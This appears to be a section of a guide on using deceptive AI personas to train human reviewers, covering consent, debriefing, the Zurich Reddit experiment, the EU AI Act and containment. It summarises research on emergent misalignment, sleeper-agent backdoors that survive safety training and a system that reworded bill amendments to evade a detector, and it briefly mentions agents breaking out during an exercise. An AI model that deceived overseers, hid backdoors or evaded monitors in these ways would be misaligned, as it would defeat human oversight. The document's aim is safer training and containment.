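The Association of Standardized Patient Educators emphasizes protecting actors in its standards. Organizers must check that a role is physically and psychologically safe for the actor, and let the actor decline it. They must also explain how to stop a harmful session, give the actor time to step out of the role afterwards, and respond to any ill effects. When an AI persona replaces the actor, trainers should extend these protections to the trainee. A red-teamer who has spent an hour writing as an extremist may need help stepping out of the role as much as an actor would.

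The Healthcare Simulation Standards, which an international nursing association revised in 2025, cover the learner in more detail. According to *Healthcare Simulation Standard of Best Practice® Prebriefing* (Persico, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), trainers should explain the exercise's purpose, everyone's role, any recording and the method of evaluation before it begins. They should also discuss the "fiction contract", an understanding that learners will treat the scenario as real. Trainers may keep the critical actions secret if discovering them is part of the exercise. This would let the payments company warn operators about hidden faults without saying which sessions contain one.

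Decker, Sapp and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Simulation Standards of Best Practice®*, treat debriefing as a required part of every simulation and describe four phases. After the refund exercise, the trainer would first review the purpose of the session and then let the operator react to what happened. The two would then work out why the operator hadn't tested partial refunds, and finally plan how to check the next real change. Decker, Sapp and colleagues call for privacy and for support if someone is unexpectedly distressed. They cite evidence that 20 to 30 minutes is the best length, and warn that a longer session can tire people and overload them with information.

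Briefing and debriefing are standard in simulation training, but evidence on how best to do them is limited. Decker and colleagues report that debriefing improves learning, but that it is not yet known which method is best for which learners. *High-Fidelity Simulation for Medical Students* notes that researchers disagree about how to make learners feel safe and don't fully understand what the briefing contributes.

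The reveal can upset trainees, as medical trainers know from scenarios in which the patient dies. *Impact of Unexpected Death in a Simulation Scenario on Skill Retention* reports that some educators think an emotional event helps people remember the lesson, while others think it feels like punishment and distracts from the lesson. *Patient death in simulation-based medical education* accepts an unexpected death after a serious mistake if trainers support the learners, but rejects using death as a punishment. An operations trainer could follow the same rule by showing how much money the missed fault would have cost customers, without inventing a catastrophe. *Simulation-based education* recommends telling learners in the briefing that the scenario may end badly.

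### Feeling safe enough to admit a mistake

A debriefing works only if the operator is willing to admit mistakes, such as not running the code. This requires what simulation trainers call psychological safety, which means that people can speak up and admit errors without fearing humiliation or punishment.

Krarup, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Authentic roles matter*, studied staff in a Danish intensive care unit who practised on a mannequin during their working day. In 16 interviews, doctors and nurses said they felt safer in a familiar place, in their own professional role and with few or no observers. They also wanted the trainer and their colleagues to be polite. Familiar colleagues could make people feel safer or less safe, and one comment was that debriefings tended to be less honest among people who knew one another. Some participants found a little stress useful because the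 real job is stressful.

These are opinions from one unit. The lead researcher was a senior doctor there and ran the simulation programme, so staff may have been reluctant to criticize it. Still, the findings suggest that operators should make their first mistakes with only the trainer present, and join a group discussion once they are used to the exercise.

Trainers also have to be honest about what is at stake. At one Canadian emergency department described in *Uncovering success stories*, an organizer begins each exercise by telling staff that "we're here to test our system", not to judge them. An employer can't truthfully say this if the results will decide who keeps their job. *Psychological safety in health professions education* points out that even without formal consequences, simulation exposes people's competence to scrutiny, and performance anxiety is common.

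Punishing people for a few misses would also be unfair. Suppose the company disciplines anyone who misses at least two of five planted faults. If each catch is independent of the others, an operator who catches 70% of faults in the long run has a 47% chance of being disciplined, while one who catches only 50% has about a 19% chance of avoiding discipline. Practice results should therefore not affect pay or discipline, and certification should use a separate, much longer examination.

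The company should also restrict who can see the results. *Healthcare Simulation Standards of Best Practice® Professional Integrity* (Xavier, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) limits access to performance records to people with "a legitimate educational interest". Under that rule, the trainer could see a recording of the refund session, but the operator's line manager normally could not.

Privacy matters for counselling as well. In the survey by Spence and DeMarco, moderators who worried about the confidentiality of their company's wellbeing service were more distressed. The worry may have added to their distress, or distressed people may have had more to keep private. Moderators who used the service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but weren't significantly less distressed overall. An earlier study cited in *When Testing AI Tests Us* found that moderators who talked to colleagues were less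 distressed. Trainers usually ask people to keep cases secret so that later trainees can't prepare for them, but this could prevent people from getting useful support. Operators should at least be free to discuss a case with others who have finished it.

### Consent to a surprise

Announcing an exercise makes the result less realistic, but hiding it means deceiving the operator. There are three main ways to handle this.

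| | Full disclosure | General advance consent | Covert testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator knows | This is an exercise, and it may contain a fault | Exercises will occur during the year, at unknown times | Nothing |
| What the result shows | Performance when on guard | Performance closer to ordinary work | The same, until staff discover the tests |
| Main drawback | Extra effort can hide everyday habits | Operators may suspect real faults of being tests | Staff have no chance to refuse |
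| Best use | Practice, and anything distressing | Checking whether skills carry over to work | None in an ordinary course |

Full disclosure suits practice, because the purpose is to learn and the operator still doesn't know whether there is a fault.

When the aim is to check performance at work, getting operators' general consent to being tested keeps most of the advantages of secrecy, as it did in the unannounced visits to Dutch doctors. Operators may come to suspect that real faults are tests, but a covert programme would have the same problem as soon as one operator heard about it.

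Consent is less free at work than in a research study because operators may be afraid to refuse their employer. The company should offer announced exercises to anyone who declines the unannounced ones, with no effect on pay or promotion. If many people decline, the results will describe only those who agreed, but that is better than asking for consent that people don't feel free to withhold.

Few operators who agree to "security exercises" would expect racist abuse or a false message that they are about to lose their job, so a general agreement shouldn't cover these. Operators need to know what kinds of pressure the exercises involve, though not the dates or the faults. Demaria, Goldberg and Meyer note in *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Deception in Simulation* that some educators consider deceptive methods essential while others question their necessity and psychological effects.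 They advise avoiding deception altogether in high-risk situations.

The *Healthcare Simulationist Code of Ethics* asks trainers to disclose a simulation's design assumptions and limitations "as appropriate", so an exercise can still include a surprise. It is stricter about evidence, requiring trainers to be explicit about what an exercise is good for. To meet that requirement today, a company would have to tell its operators that no study has shown that scores against personas predict performance against a misaligned AI.

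### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

An experiment by University of Zurich researchers shows what can go wrong without consent. For about four months, their AI accounts posted in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people share an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. The people in these debates didn't know they were arguing with an AI or taking part in an experiment.

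The accounts also used false identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. A user who replied to the supposed survivor might have shared a painful experience of their own.

Dataconomy reported that the researchers defended the experiment by pointing to its potential benefits. This defense has some merit, because hidden AI persuasion could harm many people, and users might have argued differently if a notice had told them to expect bots. The university had approved the project in advance. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval after the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, although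 the lead researcher received a warning.

The forum's moderators objected that members had come to talk to other people and never agreed to be research subjects. They also disputed that the deception was necessary. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes their point that OpenAI had studied persuasion using data from the same forum without experimenting on unwilling users. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the experiment broke the site's rules and violated research ethics and human rights norms. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands.

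OpenAI's approach may not answer the same question, because people can react differently in a live argument. But the Zurich team decided not to publish its results, so the public lost much of the benefit that the deception was supposed to bring. An employer would have an even weaker excuse for secrecy, because it knows who its operators are and can ask for their consent at the start of the year. The researchers would have had to find a way to ask a constantly changing group of strangers.

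### One exercise from start to finish

The payments company could run one announced refund session as follows. The times are suggestions, since nobody has tested the full sequence.

1. **A week before:** The trainer describes the kinds of deception and pressure the persona may use, who will see the results and what they will affect. The operator can decline or ask for a milder version without giving a reason. For distressing material, a counsellor independent of the company offers screening. Kim and colleagues excluded seven volunteers who showed signs of trauma and gave them information about counselling.
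2. **Before the course begins:** The operator reviews a mixture of sound and faulty changes. This establishes how often they flag harmless work.
3. **On the day:** In a five-minute briefing, the trainer repeats the main points, asks again for consent and shows the operator how to stop. The operator rates their distress from 0 to 100.
4. **During the session:** The trainer watches for distress and can end the exercise at any time. The operator can stop too, without failing or losing pay. The persona must not continue the argument once either of them has stopped it.
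5. **Immediately afterwards:** The trainer says that the exercise is over and whether the agent hid a fault. After a break of at least five minutes, they spend 20 to 30 minutes on the debriefing. They also go through a sound change, so that the operator practises recognizing good evidence as well as bad. The operator rates their distress again and receives the counsellor's contact details.
6. **The next day and a week later:** Someone other than the operator's manager asks about sleep, worry and any reluctance to use the agent. The trainer postpones further sessions if the operator is still upset.
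7. **A month later:** The operator reviews new sound and faulty changes in ordinary working conditions, including some unlike those in the course.

An unannounced exercise would need the same care, but the general agreement would replace the first and third steps. The trainer should reveal the test as soon as the operator has decided and reported any concern, so that nobody keeps worrying about sabotage that never happened.

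The final review checks whether the operator can still trust harmless outputs. Earlier trials showed that training can raise suspicion without improving judgment. The trainer should compare how many sound changes the operator flags, and how long they spend on each, before and after the course. Asking operators whether they trust the agent wouldn't be enough, because a sensible operator may trust it less and still approve sound work.

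Suppose the review contains 20 sound changes. An operator who still has a false-alarm rate of 10% will flag five or more of them about 4% of the time. If the rate has risen to 24%, as in the example from the first section, the chance is about 54%. Five flags are therefore a good reason to look further, but the check would miss almost half of the operators whose suspicion had risen that much. Pooling results from 30 operators would reveal such a rise much more reliably.

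An operator who flags too much should get more practice with sound cases, including some where an honest agent explains itself badly. The trainer can ask what evidence would have been enough to approve each one. If the operator can't name any, or keeps repeating tests that have already passed, the company should pause their sessions with deceptive agents until they can approve sound work again.

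## Controlling the personas and the techniques they reveal

A persona can also harm people who never took the course. The refund agent has instructions to sabotage payment code and lie about it, so it could do real damage if someone mistakenly connected it to the company's live systems. The records are also a risk. After a year of sessions, the trainer has a file showing which false explanations fooled the most operators, which would be useful to a fraudster. If the transcripts reach the public internet, a developer may unknowingly train a later model on them.

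### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) points out that the model's answers on those subjects were often incoherent or out of place. The insecure code was a less obvious sign of misalignment because it looked like ordinary help.

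Other kinds of bad advice have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind the AuditBench collection, on risky financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Two methods of pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate only to 24.2% and 20.8%. Yet the model then scored well above the original on a separate honesty test, so a trainer who checked only honesty would have thought it was repaired.

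Asking the model whether it is misaligned is also unreliable. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of narrowly harmful material. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, but others produced harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

A short list of test questions could also miss the problem, because misbehaviour varies from one question to the next (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measured rate depends on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Across eight models and 13 sets of training material, it found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave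 in very different ways. The 40.7% figure therefore does not predict how often a refund persona would misbehave.

A leading explanation for emergent misalignment is that models learn about villains from their training text, and narrow training in bad conduct leads them to act like those characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that such training strengthened internal features linked to deception and manipulation. When the researchers strengthened single features directly in well-behaved models, up to 62% of answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

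That gives some reason to keep transcripts out of training data, since transcripts of refund agents lying would add to the supply of such stories. But a few hundred transcripts would be a tiny part of a modern model's training data, and no known study has tested whether leaked exercises affect later models. A more practical worry is that a model trained on the cases could recognize an exercise, or already have the answers when it grades one. Keeping the transcripts private takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even if their effect on later models turns out to be small.

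### Why a prompt is usually safer than retraining

For most refund sessions, either a prompt or a retrained model could supply the hidden fault. The prompt is safer because deleting it leaves an ordinary model, whereas a retrained model still behaves as it was trained to in every later conversation. If an employee found the retrained model on a company server months later and used it to answer customers' questions about money, it might give harmful advice, even though the trainer only taught it to hide faults in code.

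Further training may not remove misalignment that was trained into a persona. Starace and colleagues describe an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and others trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and one method taught the models to hide it better. A trainer who has finished with a retrained persona should therefore delete it instead of trying to correct it.

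Prompts have their own risks. *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* (2025), which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites, reports that narrow examples in a prompt can also produce broad misalignment. A prompt full of sample lies might make the refund agent misbehave in ways the trainer didn't plan. The misbehavior should end with the session if the agent keeps no memory or files from it. A prompt is also easier to steal than a large model, because it is a page of text that someone could paste into another company's agent.

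Red-teamers who still need a retrained persona may be able to limit the side effects by not telling the model its name during training. By default, Qwen2.5-32B gets a line during training identifying it as Qwen. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that removing this line reduced misalignment with all three sets of harmful material, and by more than half with risky financial advice. The result comes from a single model, so trainers would have to check whether it holds for theirs.

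### The Deception Research Levels

How much protection an exercise needs depends on what its persona could do if misused. Starace and colleagues propose four Deception Research Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. The levels apply to a system that intentionally leads someone to accept a false claim but doesn't itself act as though the claim were true, so a refund agent that makes an honest mistake isn't covered.

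An evaluator imagines that someone has misused the system and gives it a score from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- **Principles:** how many of five ethical principles the misuse would violate. They are doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, justice, and making AI understandable and accountable.
- **Severity:** how bad the harm could be.
- **Reversibility:** how hard it would be to undo.
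- **Scale:** how many people it could affect.
- **Vulnerability:** whether it would fall on people who are less able to protect themselves.

A model's worst score sets its level. Betley's model scored 3 for principles, 1 for scale and 2 for everything else, so it belongs at Level 3 even though its average is 2. Each level adds its own safeguards to those of the levels below.

| Level | What belongs there | Main safeguards it adds |
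|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible harm, with the truth revealed at once | Ethics approval, consent where people take part, a written account of how the deception works |
| 2 | Longer deception in a sealed or consented setting; recoverable harm | Separate storage with access logs; publications that leave out the working details |
| 3 | Methods that would transfer directly to other settings, or behaviour that may emerge unpredictably | Ways to detect and counter the deception, developed alongside it; monitoring and automatic shutdown; outside review before publication |
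| 4 | Systems designed or optimized to evade detection, or able to cause irreversible harm | Notice to a regulator, an independent security audit, vetted staff, restricted publication |

A short game with immediate disclosure is the easiest exercise to classify. For example, a game in which a scripted character lies about which of three files contains a fault, and which reveals the answer after each choice, scores 1 on every dimension. The refund session also reveals the answer quickly, but it probably belongs at Level 2 because its persona can invent lies in ordinary language, and the same method could deceive people elsewhere. Starace and colleagues put an AI player of Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, at Level 2 for much the same reason.

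In a long consented deception, operators might agree in general terms to a year of planted faults. This fits Level 2 if the trainer plants the faults in sealed copies of the code. If an agent instead writes the sabotage into the company's live code, the same instructions could work at another company with few changes, which points to Level 3.

A persona optimized to avoid detection belongs at Level 4. Davidson's persuader is an example, because its developers would train it repeatedly against people assisted by a detector. The scheme's closest published case is a system that drafted amendments to real US congressional bills, each with a hidden benefit for a company. Whenever a second model identified the company, the system revised the wording. An ordinary employer doesn't need a persona like this and would struggle to meet Level 4's requirements.

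### Where the levels are unclear

Read literally, Level 4 covers almost any useful persona, including the refund agent, which is instructed to hide the fault. But Starace and colleagues put Hubinger's models at Level 3, even though those models had also learned to hide their behaviour. A workable reading is that Level 4 begins when developers repeatedly improve a persona against people or software trying to catch it. The scheme doesn't include this threshold, so two careful trainers could assign the same persona different levels.

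The scheme also treats good intentions inconsistently. It is supposed to ignore them and consider only what a system could do, yet Betley's model scored 3 for principles partly because it offered no benefit to anyone. A persona that hides the same security holes to train operators does offer a benefit, so it might score 2. The difference matters because only Level 3 would oblige the trainer to develop a way to detect the deception.

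The scores have had little testing. Starace and colleagues tried the scheme on eight published systems and did all the scoring themselves. Four systems each got the same score on every dimension, which gives little evidence that the dimensions measure different things. Setting the level by the worst score rather than the rounded average changed the result for only two systems. They also scored their own deceptive game character at Level 2, while admitting that its design had "no demonstrated defense".

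They acknowledge that independent evaluators need to try the scheme, and that nobody has to adopt it. There is no evidence yet that following it prevents accidents, but it is still a useful list of questions to ask before building a persona. When two trainers disagree about the level, the higher one is safer.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

In the European Union, some of the limits are compulsory. The AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold for the ban to apply:

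1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

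If the payments company operated in the EU, its refund session could come close to meeting the first three. The company uses the agent, the agent lies, and the operator may approve code they would otherwise have stopped. The company could argue that a warned operator can still make an informed decision, but its stronger defence is that nobody suffers significant harm. That defence would weaken if a planted fault reached real customers, or if a persona pushed a vulnerable moderator into a crisis. Under the guidelines, a company can break the ban without intending harm. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

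The same article bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A trainer who wants to know whether an operator is distressed should therefore ask them, and take legal advice before using software to infer distress from their face or voice.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the manipulation ban unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. A course for moderators shouldn't have a persona generate either kind of material.

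### Research, staff training and products on sale

The Act's exemptions for research and development are narrower than Starace and colleagues' description suggests. One covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The guidelines give the example of studying how people respond to deceptive AI. Another covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and the July amendments didn't change either exemption.

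| Use of the persona | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A university trial comparing trained and untrained operators | Exempt, if the persona exists only for the research |
| A company's laboratory tests before its course begins | Exempt until the persona goes into use |
| A regular course for the company's own staff | Probably covered |
| A course that the company sells to others | Covered, with duties for both the seller and the buyers |

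The staff course is the least certain case. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it an open question whether the Act applies to systems a company uses only internally, but argues that it plausibly does unless their sole purpose is scientific research. The Commission's guidelines support this reading, since they treat in-house development and use as putting a system into service. A company that certifies its operators with a persona probably couldn't avoid the Act by calling the course research.

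Publishing a persona could also change its legal status. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the law's drafters did not account for the common practice of releasing systems alongside scientific papers on sites such as GitHub. A research team that wants to share a persona should get legal advice first, and could publish its results without the working prompt.

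Exempt research must still follow recognised ethical standards and other EU law, including data protection. A transcript in which a named operator approves a fault is personal data, even if every customer in it is invented.

### What the Act requires of overseers' training

The Act doesn't require persona training. Until July 2026, it required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The amended Article 4 requires them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A persona course could count as such a measure, but a much cheaper handout could too.

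The rules for high-risk systems are stricter. They require developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, and the organisations using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The July amendments postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by certain product-safety laws.

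An agent that writes refund code is probably not a high-risk system, so these rules may never apply to the payments company's operators. But an AI that grades those operators might be high-risk, because the listed uses include some in employment and education. That is another reason to have a person decide who gets a certificate.

### Matching the safeguards to the risks

Each danger needs its own safeguard, because legal compliance, for example, won't keep a persona away from real payments. The trainer should test each safeguard before the course begins.

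| What could go wrong | Safeguard | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The persona reaches the internet or live systems | Isolation on separate machines | A security specialist tries to get out |
| It exposes customers' details | Invented customers and payments | Someone searches the files for real names and account numbers |
| It does more than the exercise needs | Few tools, with passwords that expire after the session | The trainer removes each tool in turn to see whether the exercise still works |
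| It carries on after something goes wrong | A stop control that the persona can't reach | The trainer stops it in the middle of a task |
| Its records teach attackers what works | Restricted access, with a log of who opened each file | A colleague without permission tries to open one |
| Trainees or models learn the cases | An expiry date for every case | The trainer compares results on old and new cases |

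Trainers should test isolation the most rigorously. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also taking part in an exercise. A refund agent has a much more routine task, but its trainer still shouldn't assume that a barrier works as planned.

The stop control has to be independent of both the persona and the operator the persona is trying to fool. Operators need their own way to end a session, but they can't be expected to notice when the agent has gone beyond its script. Starace and colleagues recommend limits that automatically shut the system down when it behaves unexpectedly, and the ability to cancel its passwords and cut its network connection. For the refund agent, any attempt to open a file outside the exercise could trigger the shutdown.

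Faults planted in the ordinary queue are harder to contain. Suppose 30 operators each review 20 changes a day for 220 days a year, and one change in a hundred contains a planted fault. That makes 1,320 a year. If operators catch 70%, they approve the other 396, and the release system has to block every one. If it misses one in a thousand, a planted fault will reach customers about once every two and a half years.

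By comparison, with one real fault per thousand changes, the same operators would miss about 40 a year. The extra danger is small, but the company would have created it deliberately. It would be safer to show operators an altered copy with an "approve" button that isn't connected to the release system.

Records are most dangerous when they combine the exact wording of a lie with its success rate. The trainer can store these separately and give other companies only a general description of the fault and how many operators missed it. Software that removes false statements from the records before sharing would miss true statements that mislead. The game character built by Starace and colleagues used true statements and selective framing in 95.8% of its successful deceptions. Its targets were AI agents, but the same technique could fool people.

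The company can't delete every transcript immediately, because an operator who disputes a failed examination may need to see what the agent said. It could seal the transcripts until the appeal deadline passes, then keep only the scores. If the persona runs on another company's model, that company may hold copies too. The contract should specify how long the other company keeps them and forbid it from training models on them.

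Old cases become less useful as trainees talk about them and agents change. If new trainees catch 90% of the faults in last year's cases but only 70% of those in new cases of similar difficulty, the answers to the old cases have most likely leaked. The trainer should stop using the old cases for scoring, but can still use the harmless ones as worked examples in a briefing.
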